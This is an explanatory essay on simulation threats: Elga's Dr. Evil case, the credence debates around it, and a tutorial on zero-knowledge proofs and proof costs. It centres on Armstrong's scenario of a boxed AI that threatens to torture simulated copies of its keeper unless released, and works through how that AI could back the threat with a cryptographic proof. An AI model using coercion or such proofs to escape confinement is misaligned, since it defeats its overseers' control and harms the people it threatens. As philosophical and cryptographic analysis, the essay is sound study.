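# Can a threatener prove to a skeptic that it is running simulations of them?

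## The simulation threat and what its maker would have to prove

In a simulation threat, a threatener tells a person that it is running simulations of them, that these copies have the same experiences as they do, and that the copies will suffer unless the person complies with a demand. The person may comply out of pity for the copies, or out of fear that they might be a copy themselves. The threat works only if the person believes that the copies exist. Someone who doubts it (the skeptic, from here on) can ask for proof, and it is far from obvious what proof a threatener could offer.

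### Dr. Evil and the honest threatener

The best-known version of the threat in philosophy is in Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil, in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth with a bomb when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The message says that the Force has just made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both are now reading the message. If Dup goes through the motions of surrender within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. The Force doesn't have to prove any of this, because Elga stipulates that Dr. Evil knows the Force never issues false or misleading messages.

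Elga thinks Dr. Evil would be wrong to dismiss the threat on the grounds that he knows who he is and doesn't care about duplicates, even confused ones. He compares Dr. Evil to O'Leary, a man locked in the trunk of his car who knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that at 2:00 he won't remember having woken before. When O'Leary wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier awakening, but this isn't evidence that it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either. Likewise, Dr. Evil's memories of growing up as Dr. Evil aren't evidence that he is Dr. Evil, because Dup has the same memories, even though his are false.

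Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil. His plans aren't worth an even chance of torture, so he ought to surrender. The argument relies on a principle of indifference, under which similar centered worlds deserve equal credence (degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1). A centered world is a possible world together with one person in it and one time. Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centers are in subjectively indistinguishable states. With N duplicates instead of one, Dr. Evil's credence that he is the original falls to 1/(N + 1).

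The principle divides a person's credence only among the inhabitants of a single possible world, so by itself it doesn't settle whether the actual world contains copies. Elga rejects as absurd the stronger claim that all indistinguishable predicaments deserve equal credence, since you would then have to take the idea that you are a brain in a vat as seriously as the idea that you are an ordinary person. If a skeptic's credence that N copies exist is p, their credence in being one of them is p × N/(N + 1), which is never more than p. Elga thinks it is reasonable to give very little credence to ordinary skeptical hypotheses on which most of what one believes is false. That default no longer applies once a person is confident that duplicates in their own state exist, so a threatener has to make the skeptic confident that they do.

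Elga was not entirely comfortable with the result. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state matching his own and each to be tortured if it ever surrendered. The Force could have answered with thousands of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) discusses the same principle in connection with other self-location puzzles, and also describes it as somewhat unsettling that the principle favours situations with many duplicates.

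### Whether the principle holds

Elga argues for indifference with a case in which researchers duplicate a man named Al in his sleep and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. In a variant called Coma, only Al wakes up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes up if it lands tails. Elga holds that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still assign heads a probability of 10%. This claim and two premises that Elga regards as uncontroversial together imply that Al should split his credence evenly between being Al and being the duplicate.

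Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) argue in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* that the step about Coma assumes what it is meant to show. For anyone who leans towards being Al, waking up is evidence about the coin, because Al wakes only if it landed heads. If a man starts out 90% confident that he is Al, the original, Bayes' theorem raises his credence in heads from 10% to (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1), which is one half. His credence in heads stays at 10% only if he starts out 50% confident that he is Al. This undermines Elga's derivation but does not refute the principle. Azhar and colleagues think equal credence is reasonable when there is no reason to favour either identity, and they agree that Dr. Evil ought to surrender, provided he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans.

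Brian Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, criticizes the principle itself. He distinguishes ignorance that justifies a particular probability, such as a gambler's ignorance of where a fair roulette ball will land, from ignorance that supports no precise number, such as ours about whether a nuclear attack will hit an American city this century. Weatherson puts Dr. Evil's ignorance of his identity in the second group. Symmetry then requires only that Dr. Evil give both hypotheses the same range of credence, which could be 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.8, or 0 to 1. Weatherson also objects that if there are infinitely many duplicates, equal credence means zero for each, but the credences must add up to 1 because one is certain to be somebody.

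David Builes (2024), in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, replies that one can restrict the principle to finite cases, and that ranges don't remove the arbitrariness, since any particular range needs as much defense as any particular number. Builes also imagines two people with identical evidence, one of whom is about to be tortured. If you are one of them and think the other is probably the victim, the other thinks the same about you, and it is hard to see what would justify either belief.

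The dispute matters less to a threatener than it might seem. On Weatherson's view, Dr. Evil can't put his chance of torture at exactly one half, and Weatherson holds that such ignorance gives little or no guidance for action. But someone who can only place his chance of torture somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8 has little reason to feel safe.

A deliberate bias looks like a better escape, though it does not help much against large numbers of duplicates. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines the view that a rational person gives less prior credence to being someone who is massively deceived than to being someone in the same world who is not. It represents this bias by a discount factor. At a factor of 0.1, a person with one deceived duplicate is about 91% confident of being the original, which may be enough to defy the Philosophy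 Defense Force. With a million deceived duplicates, the same factor leaves a credence of about 1 in 100,000 in being the original. Another drawback is that, in one of the paper's cases, the bias makes the two outcomes of a fair coin toss unequal in prior probability.

According to the same draft, if you accept indifference and a theory implies that most people with your evidence live in simulations, you must either doubt the theory or conclude that you are probably deceived. Dogramaci and colleagues give the example of a society that is developing the technology to put people in vats. Someone who accepts indifference but refuses to conclude that they are deceived must become very confident that the technology will fail, however well the work is going. The target of a simulation threat faces the same choice, and doubting that the copies exist is much easier as long as the only evidence for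 them is the threatener's word.

### A threat that nobody vouches for

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, who works on the risks of advanced AI, described such a case. An AI confined to a machine with a text terminal has failed to persuade its keeper, Dave, to release it. As Dave turns to leave, the AI threatens to create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that the copies will start in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and live through everything he has experienced since, and that it will torture only those who decide not to release it. It then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the machine.

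If there are three million copies and indifference is correct, Dave's credence that he is the man outside should be about one in three million. But Armstrong's original version lacks Elga's stipulation that the threatener, the Philosophy Defense Force, is trustworthy. Armstrong's AI wants something from Dave, would benefit from lying, and could do so in a few lines of text. Armstrong later added a note inviting readers to also consider an AI known from its design to be trustworthy, which restores the stipulation. Without it, could anything guarantee the truth of the threat to a skeptic who has every reason to distrust the threatener?

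That depends on what the guarantee has to cover. Armstrong's threat contains at least five separate claims:

1. The threatener executed a given program. If it did not, the threat is a bluff.
2. The program is running now, in the stated number of instances. A run that ended last week leaves nobody to rescue, and the number sets the odds: under indifference, one copy leaves the skeptic an even chance of being the original, a million copies almost none.
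3. The program is a faithful model of the skeptic, close to them in behaviour and in inner state. Elga's principle applies only to people whose states are subjectively indistinguishable. A simulation of a stranger might move the skeptic to pity, but it gives them no reason to wonder which of the two they are.
4. The simulated person is conscious. A program that feels nothing cannot suffer, and it has no experiences that the skeptic could mistake for their own.
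5. The threatener will harm the simulated person if the skeptic refuses, and will hold back if the skeptic complies. Both halves count, because nobody gains by giving in to a threatener that will go ahead with the torture anyway.

In Elga's story, all of this follows from the honesty of the Philosophy Defense Force. Consciousness is hardly in question there either, since Dup seems to be a bodily duplicate living in a physical replica of the battlestation.

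Armstrong's threat depends on all five claims being true. A skeptic who gives each claim a credence of 0.8 and treats them as independent should therefore give the whole threat 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. (If the claims are not independent, each credence after the first has to be conditional on the earlier claims being true.) Proving the first claim with certainty would raise the total only to about 0.41. The credence in the whole threat also can't exceed the credence in its least likely claim. Someone who gives a credence of 0.05 to the idea that any program could feel pain should give the threat at most 0.05, however good the evidence for the other four claims.

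Trust in the threatener, by contrast, can support all five claims at once. Suppose the skeptic is 80% sure that the threatener is both honest and well informed, and would otherwise believe nothing in the message. Then the skeptic's probability that all five claims are true is also 80%. A threatener without a reputation has to argue for each claim separately.

A low total doesn't dispose of the threat, though, because the threatener chooses the stakes. Three million copies tortured for a thousand years each come to three billion years of torture, and even at odds of one in a million the expected amount is three thousand years. A demand that rests on a tiny probability of an enormous loss is usually called Pascal's mugging. The mugger's difficulty is that anyone can name a bigger number, including a rival who demands the opposite. *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a forum question that builds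 on Armstrong's case, removes the message altogether. Its threatener is an alien in another branch of the multiverse, and the victim has to work out unaided that the alien might simulate and torture them. The post's answer to the point about rivals is that such aliens would probably share some practical aims, so their demands would not cancel out. That gives the victim little basis for knowing what any of them wants. Evidence tied to a particular threatener and a particular set of copies would make the threat much more credible, since it would distinguish it from all the others that somebody could equally well have made up.

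### What proof could do for the threatener

Opinions divide on whether such evidence is possible and whether it ought to matter.

On one view, proof can replace trust. Dr. Evil believes the message because of who sent it, but people also believe things they can check for themselves. Cryptographers have built proof systems, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a precisely stated claim about a computation is true. These are meant to work even if the verifier thinks the prover is a liar. Some chips can sign a statement identifying the program an operator has loaded into them. A hostile AI might then use a proof system or such a chip to provide the guarantee that Elga had to stipulate.

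A more skeptical view is that the tools can prove only the first of the five claims, that a program ran. They don't show whether the program models this particular skeptic, whether it feels anything, or what its owner will do to it tomorrow. To prove any of these as a claim about a computation, someone would first have to state it as one. A record of a past run may not even show how many copies are running now.

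Others hold that even proof of all five claims should not change what the skeptic does. A threatener makes and proves a threat because it expects the skeptic to give way. A skeptic with a settled policy of never giving way, or of never looking at the proof, removes that incentive, and a threatener able to simulate them faithfully could find this out before sending any message. A person could consistently combine this view with either of the other two, since it is about how to act and they are about what anyone can show.

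## How a threatener could prove by cryptography that a program was executed

If it is possible to simulate a person on a computer at all, then the simulation is a program that starts from some data and runs for some number of steps. Cryptographers can prove statements about the running of programs, and in principle their methods work whatever the program computes. So anyone who grants that a threatener could run a copy of them should also grant that, leaving aside the cost, it could prove that it had run the program. The statement to prove would be something like this:

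> I hold a program and a starting state with these fingerprints, and running the program for T steps gives this output and a final state with this fingerprint.

A fingerprint, or commitment, is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. For Dave, the keeper in Armstrong's story, the starting state would be the simulated Dave and his surroundings when the run begins. The output could be whatever the simulated Dave types at his terminal.

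P is the program, and s(0), s(1), and so on up to s(T) are its successive states, which together form the execution trace. Dave sees the three fingerprints, the number T and the output, but P and the states stay secret. The statement is true if P, s(0) and s(T) match their fingerprints, if each state s(i + 1) results from running one step of P on s(i), and if s(T) contains the output.

Researchers already prove statements of this kind about AI systems. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a method for companies that sell access to a language model but keep its weights (the numbers it has learned) secret. The company publishes a commitment to its model, hidden instructions and settings. It then proves to a client that it holds a trace that is consistent with that commitment and produced the answer the client received. Song assumes that the company is fully malicious, and the proof reveals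 neither the weights nor the hidden instructions. The threatener needs nearly the same proof, with a model of Dave in place of the language model and the copy's words in place of the answer.

FlashProve-Next checks only a random sample of the computation. At its default settings, a company could skip just under half of the work, measured by compute, and still pass. That may be enough to catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but a threatener's proof would have to cover every step.

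### What makes a proof convincing

The idea of a proof between parties who distrust each other goes back to *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985). Until then, computer scientists had mostly thought of a proof as a text that a reader can check line by line. The paper compares such proofs to those in a book, and interactive proofs to those a lecturer explains in class, where the audience can ask questions. In an interactive proof, a prover and a verifier exchange messages, and the verifier chooses its questions by tossing coins. The verifier may accept a false statement, but only with a tiny probability.

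One of the paper's examples is about squares in modular arithmetic, where you keep only the remainder after dividing by some number m. If m is large and you don't know its factors, nobody knows an efficient way to tell which numbers are squares modulo m. A very powerful prover can still convince you that some number x isn't a square. You pick a random number r, toss a coin where the prover can't see it, and send either r² or x times r², depending on the coin. If x isn't a square, x times r² isn't either, so the prover can tell which one you sent. But if x is a square, both messages are random squares, and the prover can only guess. If the prover answers correctly 100 times in a row, either x is not a square or the prover made 100 lucky guesses, which has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

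You have learned a fact you couldn't have worked out yourself, from a party you have no reason to believe. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the verifier has to trust only its own coin tosses, and doesn't even need to know what the prover is. This makes the method attractive to a threatener without a reputation.

The paper requires two properties of such a system. Completeness means that if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier with probability close to 1. Soundness means that if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it with more than negligible probability. A probability is negligible if, for every power k, it falls below 1/nᵏ once the length n of the statement is large enough.

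The 1985 definition required soundness to hold even against provers with unlimited computing power, but many practical systems guarantee it only when that power is limited. The textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) calls these systems arguments, to distinguish them from proofs in the strict sense. With an argument, convincing "proofs" of false statements exist, but finding one would take an exorbitant amount of computation. A threatener who wants to send something short will have to use an argument.

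For the statement about Dave, soundness alone is too weak. A typical fingerprint has 256 bits, and there are vastly more programs than fingerprints, so a program with the right fingerprint and the right output almost certainly exists, whether or not the threatener has found it. Dave wants to know whether the threatener has such a program. Knowledge soundness guarantees this, because it means that a prover whom the verifier accepts must have the secret data the statement refers to. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, described proofs of this kind as evidence both that a theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof of it.

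Thaler explains that the usual definition of what it means for a machine to possess something relies on a hypothetical algorithm called an extractor. If a prover can get its proofs accepted with non-negligible probability, there must be an efficient extractor that can obtain the secret data by interacting with that prover repeatedly. Since the extractor is efficient, the prover could have run it on itself, so the prover must possess anything the extractor can find.

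The last of the four properties, zero knowledge, means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Under the 1985 paper's definition, a protocol is zero-knowledge if an efficient algorithm without access to the secret can produce transcripts that no efficient test can distinguish from genuine ones. The verifier could therefore have produced such a conversation alone. Similarly, a reporter has no reason to phone a police officer about a crime if the reporter can type out, at home, conversations that nobody could tell from the real one.

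The protocol for squares fails this test if the verifier is dishonest. A verifier that follows the rules learns nothing from the answers, since it already knows how its coins fell. But a dishonest verifier could send some other number and learn from the answer whether that number was a square. Goldwasser and colleagues needed a more complicated protocol to prevent this.

A proof can have both zero knowledge and knowledge soundness, even though knowledge soundness means that an extractor can get the secret out of the prover. The extractor can do things that Dave, the verifier, can't, such as rewinding the prover to an earlier moment and asking it a different question.

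Soundness and knowledge soundness make these proofs convincing to Dave. Zero knowledge, which popular accounts tend to emphasize, does nothing to convince him, since a prover who sends no messages also reveals nothing, without proving anything. It benefits the threatener by letting it keep the model secret. The threatener may want this because a working model of a person would be worth stealing, or because Dave might inspect the model and find that it isn't much like him. If the threatener published the program and the starting state, anyone with a big enough computer could rerun the simulation and check, which would give Dave much better evidence than any zero-knowledge proof can.

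### From theorems to computations

Early interactive proofs were impractical for checking everyday computing, because even an honest prover needed too much time for quite easy problems. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, considers someone with a weak computer who hands a job to someone with a strong one. The person with the strong computer must then prove that they did the computation correctly. One of the paper's examples is volunteers who use their home computers to search radio-telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial life, any of whom could falsely report that they found nothing.

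Their protocol requires work from the prover that is polynomial in the size S of the computation. The verifier's time is about n times a polynomial in d and log S, where n is the length of the input and d is the depth of the computation, meaning the number of operations that must be done in sequence. So if d is small, checking takes hardly longer than reading the input. Soundness holds against provers with any amount of computing power, which matters here because the prover may be a superhuman AI.

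A simulated person doesn't fit this protocol very well as it stands. What the copy thinks at one moment depends on what it thought just before, so the depth of the computation grows with the length of the simulated time. Thaler describes in detail a way around this, which is to check a record of the computation instead of redoing it. Once all the states from s(0) to s(T) are written down, one can check each step without waiting for any other, so checking the record is a shallow computation even if producing it took a very long chain of steps. But the record is far too long to send to Dave.

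### Fixing the data in advance

The threatener can keep the record and send only a fingerprint of it, commonly made with a Merkle tree. A Merkle tree uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any data into a short string, typically of 256 bits, so that nobody can find two inputs with the same result. The threatener splits the record into blocks and hashes each one. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash is left. This last hash, called the root, is the commitment.

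If Dave wants to see one block, the threatener sends him the block along with one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. Dave recomputes the path up to the root and compares the result with the root he already has. With about a million blocks, he needs only 20 hashes. The threatener can't show him a different block at the same position, because it would have to find two inputs with the same hash somewhere along the path. For a good 256-bit hash function, the best known way to do this on ordinary computers is to try about 2¹²⁸ inputs. Thaler puts the output of the entire Bitcoin network in 2022 at about 2⁶⁴ hashes per second. At that rate, the search would take nearly 600 billion years.

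A hash alone does not always hide the data. If a block holds only a yes or a no, Dave can hash both and see which one matches. So the threatener mixes a random string into each block before hashing it, as Song does in FlashProve-Next.

The threatener commits to the program and the starting state before the run, and to the trace and the final state afterwards. It must make both commitments before Dave asks his questions. Otherwise it could change the trace after hearing a question so that its answer looked correct.

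### Turning the run into equations

Take a toy program whose state is a single number. At every step it squares the number and adds 1, with all arithmetic modulo 97. Starting from 3, its trace over four steps is 3, 10, 4, 17, 96. Each step is correct if it satisfies the equation

s(i + 1) − s(i)² − 1 = 0.

A threatener could make up a trace that starts at 3 and ends at 50, but any such trace would violate at least one of the four equations.

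The state of a real computer is more complicated, but the principle is the same. In the version Thaler describes, each line of the trace lists the contents of the processor's registers (its few internal storage cells), its current place in the program, and any value it reads from memory or writes to it. One set of equations checks that each line follows from the one before, assuming that the memory works properly. A second set checks the memory. The prover sorts the lines by memory address and then by time, so that the verifier can check that every read returns the value the program last wrote to that address.

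All of this must be reduced to addition and multiplication, which takes some ingenuity. The equation b² − b = 0 ensures that b is a single bit, because only 0 and 1 satisfy it. For bits, "a and b" becomes a × b, and "a or b" becomes a + b − a × b. For division, the prover supplies a number e as the value of 1/b, and the verifier checks that e × b − 1 = 0.

Checking a few steps at random wouldn't be enough for Dave, because a single false step can fake the whole result. The threatener could let the program idle for a trillion steps and then, in one illegal step, jump to whatever final state it likes. If Dave checked a thousand steps at random, his chance of finding the false one would be one in a billion.

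Polynomials solve this problem because two different polynomials in one variable, both of degree at most d, have the same value at no more than d points. If d is small and there are billions of points to choose from, the two differ at almost all of them. The prover therefore treats the trace as a list of values of a low-degree polynomial. Changing one entry gives a different polynomial, with different values at nearly every other point, so a check at a single random point is likely to expose the change. A similar rule, the Schwartz-Zippel lemma, covers polynomials in several variables.

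Dave also doesn't want to check a trillion equations one by one, so he can ask the threatener to multiply each left-hand side by a random weight that Dave chooses and add up the results. The total is 0 if every equation holds and almost certainly isn't if even one fails, because random weights are very unlikely to make the errors cancel out. Dave then has only one claim to check, that this sum of an enormous number of terms is 0.

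### Checking a huge sum in a few questions

The sumcheck protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan checks such a sum, and is simple enough to do by hand. Thaler calls it the most important tool for designing efficient interactive proofs.

Let g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + y, again modulo 97. The threatener makes a claim about the sum of g over the four inputs in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are g(0, 0) = 0, g(0, 1) = 1, g(1, 0) = 2 and g(1, 1) = 6, so the true sum is 9. Suppose, for this example, that Dave can't add up the four values himself.

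An honest threatener claims 9. It then leaves x open, adds up over y alone, and sends Dave the result:

g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 2X + (5X + 1) = 7X + 1.

Dave puts 0 and 1 into the polynomial and gets 1 and 8, which add up to 9, so the message is consistent with the claim. Both could still be wrong, so he picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 5, and sends it to the threatener. At X = 5 the polynomial gives 36. If the message was correct, g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) must be 36, so Dave now has to check a claim about two values of g instead of four.

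The threatener now sends g(5, Y) = 16Y + 10. Dave puts in 0 and 1 again, gets 10 and 26, and finds that they add up to 36. He picks another random number, say 7. At Y = 7 the polynomial gives 122, which is 25 modulo 97. Dave now only has to check that g(5, 7) = 25, and he can do this directly. He computes 2 × 5 + 3 × 5 × 7 + 7 = 122, which is again 25 modulo 97, so he accepts.

Now suppose the threatener claims that the sum is 10. It can't send 7X + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 9 and Dave would reject it. It has to send another polynomial of degree at most 1 whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, such as 8X + 1. Two different polynomials of degree at most 1 agree at no more than one point, and these two agree only at X = 0. If Dave picks 0, the claim the threatener has to defend next is true, and it can answer honestly from then on. If he picks any other number, the threatener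 has to defend a new false claim. For the challenge 5, its polynomial gives 41, while the true value is 36.

It has to lie again, perhaps with 21Y + 10, whose values at Y = 0 and Y = 1 are 10 and 31, which add up to 41. This agrees with the correct 16Y + 10 only at Y = 0. For the challenge 7, the false polynomial gives 157, which is 60 modulo 97. Dave computes g(5, 7), gets 25, and rejects.

The liar therefore escapes detection with a probability of at most 1/97 in each round, and at most 2/97, or about 2%, over both rounds. In general, the calculations are done in a field F, which is a number system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as arithmetic modulo 97. For a polynomial in v variables with degree at most d in each, the liar's probability of escaping is at most v × d divided by the number of elements in F.

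A 2% chance of fooling Dave would be far too high, so real systems use much larger fields. Thaler says that fields of 2¹²⁸ to 2²⁵⁶ elements are common in practice. Labeling a trillion steps with zeros and ones takes 40 variables. With degree 3 in each variable and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, a liar's chance of fooling Dave is below 1 in 2¹²¹. Dave does 40 rounds of easy arithmetic instead of a trillion additions.

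In a real proof, Dave couldn't compute a value of g himself, as he did with g(5, 7) in the example, because g depends on the secret trace. But he only needs the value of g at a single random point, at the very end. The threatener supplies the values of the trace polynomials at that point and proves that they are consistent with the commitment it made at the start. A plain Merkle tree isn't enough for this, since the committed values might not come from a low-degree polynomial. The simplest remedy is for Dave to open some more randomly chosen positions and check that their values are consistent with such a polynomial.

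Sumcheck alone isn't zero-knowledge either, because a message like 7X + 1 reveals something about g. To prevent this, the prover can mask its polynomials with random ones.

### Replacing the questions with a hash function

The method so far requires the threatener and Dave to exchange messages, but in 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a way to avoid this. Dave's challenges are only random numbers, so the threatener can compute them itself by hashing everything it has sent so far. In the worked example, it would hash its claim and the polynomial 7X + 1 to get the first challenge, then hash both together with 16Y + 10 to get the second. It writes the whole exchange to a single file. Dave checks the answers as before and also checks that each challenge is the correct hash.

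A cheating prover can't choose its message to suit the challenge, because changing the message changes the hash, and so the challenge. Thaler explains that the method's security rests on treating the hash function's outputs as if they were truly random. The prover must also include the statement being proved in the hash. Some widely used systems have left it out, which let attackers prove false statements, and proof systems can fail in practice in other ways too.

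A cheat can still retry in private when a hash function generates the challenge. If the challenge is unlucky, the cheat can discard the attempt, change its first message slightly and start again, whereas in a conversation the failed attempt would have exposed it. With arithmetic modulo 97, it would succeed after about fifty attempts.

Thaler compares interactive and non-interactive proofs at an error probability of 1 in 2⁶⁰. In an interactive protocol, this may be enough for some purposes. Even 2³⁰ attempts would give a cheat only a 1 in 2³⁰ chance of success, and would take more than 30 years at one attempt per second. Without interaction, the cheat needs about 2⁶⁰ hashes, which is feasible. In 2020, computing almost 2⁶⁴ hashes of an older type cost $45,000. The usual recommendation is therefore that cheating on a non-interactive proof should take at least 2¹⁰⁰ or 2¹²⁸ steps. Dave has reason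 to insist on the higher figure, because his threatener claims to have enough computing power to simulate millions of people.

Dave could also insist on a conversation, so that he can choose the random challenges himself instead of relying on the hash function. He can pick a random element of a field with 2¹²⁸ elements by tossing a coin 128 times, so the 40 rounds would take him 5,120 tosses. A single file lets the threatener reach thousands of people at once, since anyone with the right software can check it. The record of a conversation with Dave proves little to anybody else, because they can't know whether he and the threatener agreed on the questions beforehand.

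A proof of this kind is called a zk-SNARK (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) if it is short, consists of a single message, and has both knowledge soundness and zero knowledge.

### Proofs for any program

Until fairly recently, developers who wanted a zk-SNARK for a program had to write the equations for that program by hand, which is difficult and easy to get wrong. The designers of a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, instead write the equations once, for a simple processor that exists only in software, and the same equations work for any program that runs on that processor.

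Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance*, describe how this works in RISC Zero and SP1, the two systems they consider the most mature and widely used. The developer writes an ordinary program in a language such as Rust or C++. A standard compiler translates it into instructions for RISC-V, an openly documented processor design. The zkVM emulates that processor to run the program, records the execution trace, and produces a proof from the trace. Gassmann and colleagues ran 58 programs through both systems, including standard scientific benchmarks not written with proofs in mind.

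With a zkVM, the threatener doesn't need to know how to write equations for a simulated mind. If it has a simulation that runs on an ordinary computer, it can compile the same code for a zkVM, although the proof will take vastly more computation than the simulation itself. The zkVM also makes secrecy easier. Dave could learn a good deal about a program from equations written specifically for it, but a zkVM uses the equations of a general-purpose processor, which are public and the same for everyone. The threatener can include the program in the committed data, so Dave can check that the processor followed its rules without finding out what it was doing.

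### The threat, from commitment to accepted proof

With these tools, Armstrong's AI could back up its threat as follows.

1. It prepares a program P and a starting state s(0), which it describes as a model of Dave five minutes ago, and sends Dave the fingerprints of both.
2. Dave may send back some fresh random data for the program to take in, which would tie the run to the present conversation.
3. The AI runs P in a zkVM for T steps and records the trace.
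4. It commits to the trace and sends Dave the number T, the output and the fingerprint of the final state.
5. It proves that the trace satisfies all the equations of the processor and matches the fingerprints. The challenges come either from a hash function or from Dave's coin.
6. Dave runs the checking software on a computer that he trusts. If it accepts, then either the statement is true or the AI has done something that cryptographers believe to be practically impossible.

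The cryptographic proof doesn't depend on the honesty of the AI, a chip maker or a witness. This is the best case for the view that proof can replace trust.

The procedure addresses one of the threat's five claims, that the threatener executed a given program. Strictly speaking, it shows that the threatener has a record of a run. Song likewise limits the statement in FlashProve-Next to having a trace, which leaves open which hardware produced it. The threatener might have obtained the record from somebody else. But unless there is a quicker way to get from s(0) to s(T) than computing every step, somebody must have computed them all, and Song notes that recomputing a valid trace afterwards takes at least as much computation as an honest run.

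The proof leaves the other four claims open. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that a valid proof certifies the relation encoded in the equations, and here the equations describe a processor. Because the program is secret, Dave can't tell what kind of program it was. Its fingerprint is the same length whether the program is a model of his brain or a few lines of code that idle for a trillion steps and then print "Please, Dave, let it out."

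## What such a proof costs, and what it would cost for a simulated person

Proving that a program ran takes far more computation than running it. Nobody has yet proved a run of a simulated person, so the best guide to how much computation that would take is language models, the largest programs whose runs people have proved. At the end of 2026, the faster systems take roughly 20 to 350 times as long to prove a language model's answer as the model takes to produce it. For arbitrary programs the factor is 10,000 or more. The simulation itself would also take a lot of computation, but a threatener that really is running it has already done that part.

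### What proofs of language models cost

zkLLM, from 2024, was one of the first systems that could handle a large language model. Xia and colleagues ran it on one layer of a model with 7 billion parameters and timed the same computation without a proof on the same machine. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), the proof took 341 times as long as the computation alone. With 2,048 tokens the ratio fell to 249, probably because some of the prover's work concerns the model's fixed parameters and doesn't grow with the prompt.

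Newer systems can prove a whole answer at once. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, both very small models. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor (GPU), for 6.4 cents in rental. That is 50 times as long as the same integer arithmetic takes without a proof, and about 90 times as long as fast conventional software takes. For a model that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, the run with a proof took 17 to 21 times as long as the integer arithmetic alone.

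Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so a threatener could not use them as they stand to keep its model secret. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the parameters and works on a model with 400 billion of them. According to Song, it takes 71 to 93 times the computing time that conventional software needs to read the same text. Secrecy need not add much computation. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal reports that one method of adding zero knowledge takes about 3% more work.

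Xia and colleagues' table of published systems includes an even faster one, from the company Attestable, at 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. But noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that the company had not disclosed its proof system by August 2026. Outsiders therefore could not review its soundness, so its proofs would be of little use to a skeptic.

Proving times have fallen quickly. As late as November 2025, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues) repeated an estimate that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, assuming every token needs its own proof. Sable proves twice as many tokens from a larger model in a minute and a half.

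### Why the prover is slow and the verifier fast

Xia and colleagues give several reasons why the prover is slow. AI chips are very good at multiplying 8- or 16-bit numbers, but the prover has to calculate in a finite field, whose elements take up 31 to 256 bits. It also needs every intermediate value of the computation, while an ordinary run discards most of them immediately. For a single step of fine-tuning (further training) on a 7-billion-parameter model, these values and the prover's other data take up 2.9 terabytes. The prover must encode and hash the committed data or put it through some other computationally heavy operation, and it has to do this in pieces because the data seldom fits into a GPU's memory.

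The verifier does almost none of this work, and doubling the length of the trace adds only one round to a sumcheck. A Sable proof takes 19 seconds to check on one core of an ordinary processor, and a DeepProve proof takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds, so Dave could do the checking on a laptop.

### Proving only a sample

A threatener could save work by proving only parts of the run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the prover commits to the trace of a neural network and then reveals a few random paths through it, from the output back to the input. The verifier recomputes the values along each path. The prover needs milliseconds instead of minutes, but the guarantee is weaker. The method suits customers who send many queries, any of which might expose cheating, and companies that would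 face penalties if caught. It suits Dave less well, because he receives only one threat and can't fine whoever sent it.

FlashProve-Next, Song's system, combines sampling with zero knowledge. It divides the run into blocks and picks some at random, with each block's chance depending on how much computation it takes. With 153 samples and a random seed from the client, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. The whole process took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as generating the answer. An earlier version, which uses 315 samples and needs no outside seed, took 3,878 seconds on a weaker GPU, about 1,009 times as long as generating the answer.

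The 315 samples come from three pools, 105 from each. If a share σ of a pool is bad, the probability that all 105 samples miss it is (1 − σ)¹⁰⁵. At σ = 0.5 this is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵, and even a cheater who retries 2⁶⁴ times has only a 1 in 2⁴¹ chance of success. But the system gives no guarantee against cheating on a smaller share, so it tolerates cheating on just under half. Song considers this acceptable because the usual ways of saving money spoil much more than half of the computation.

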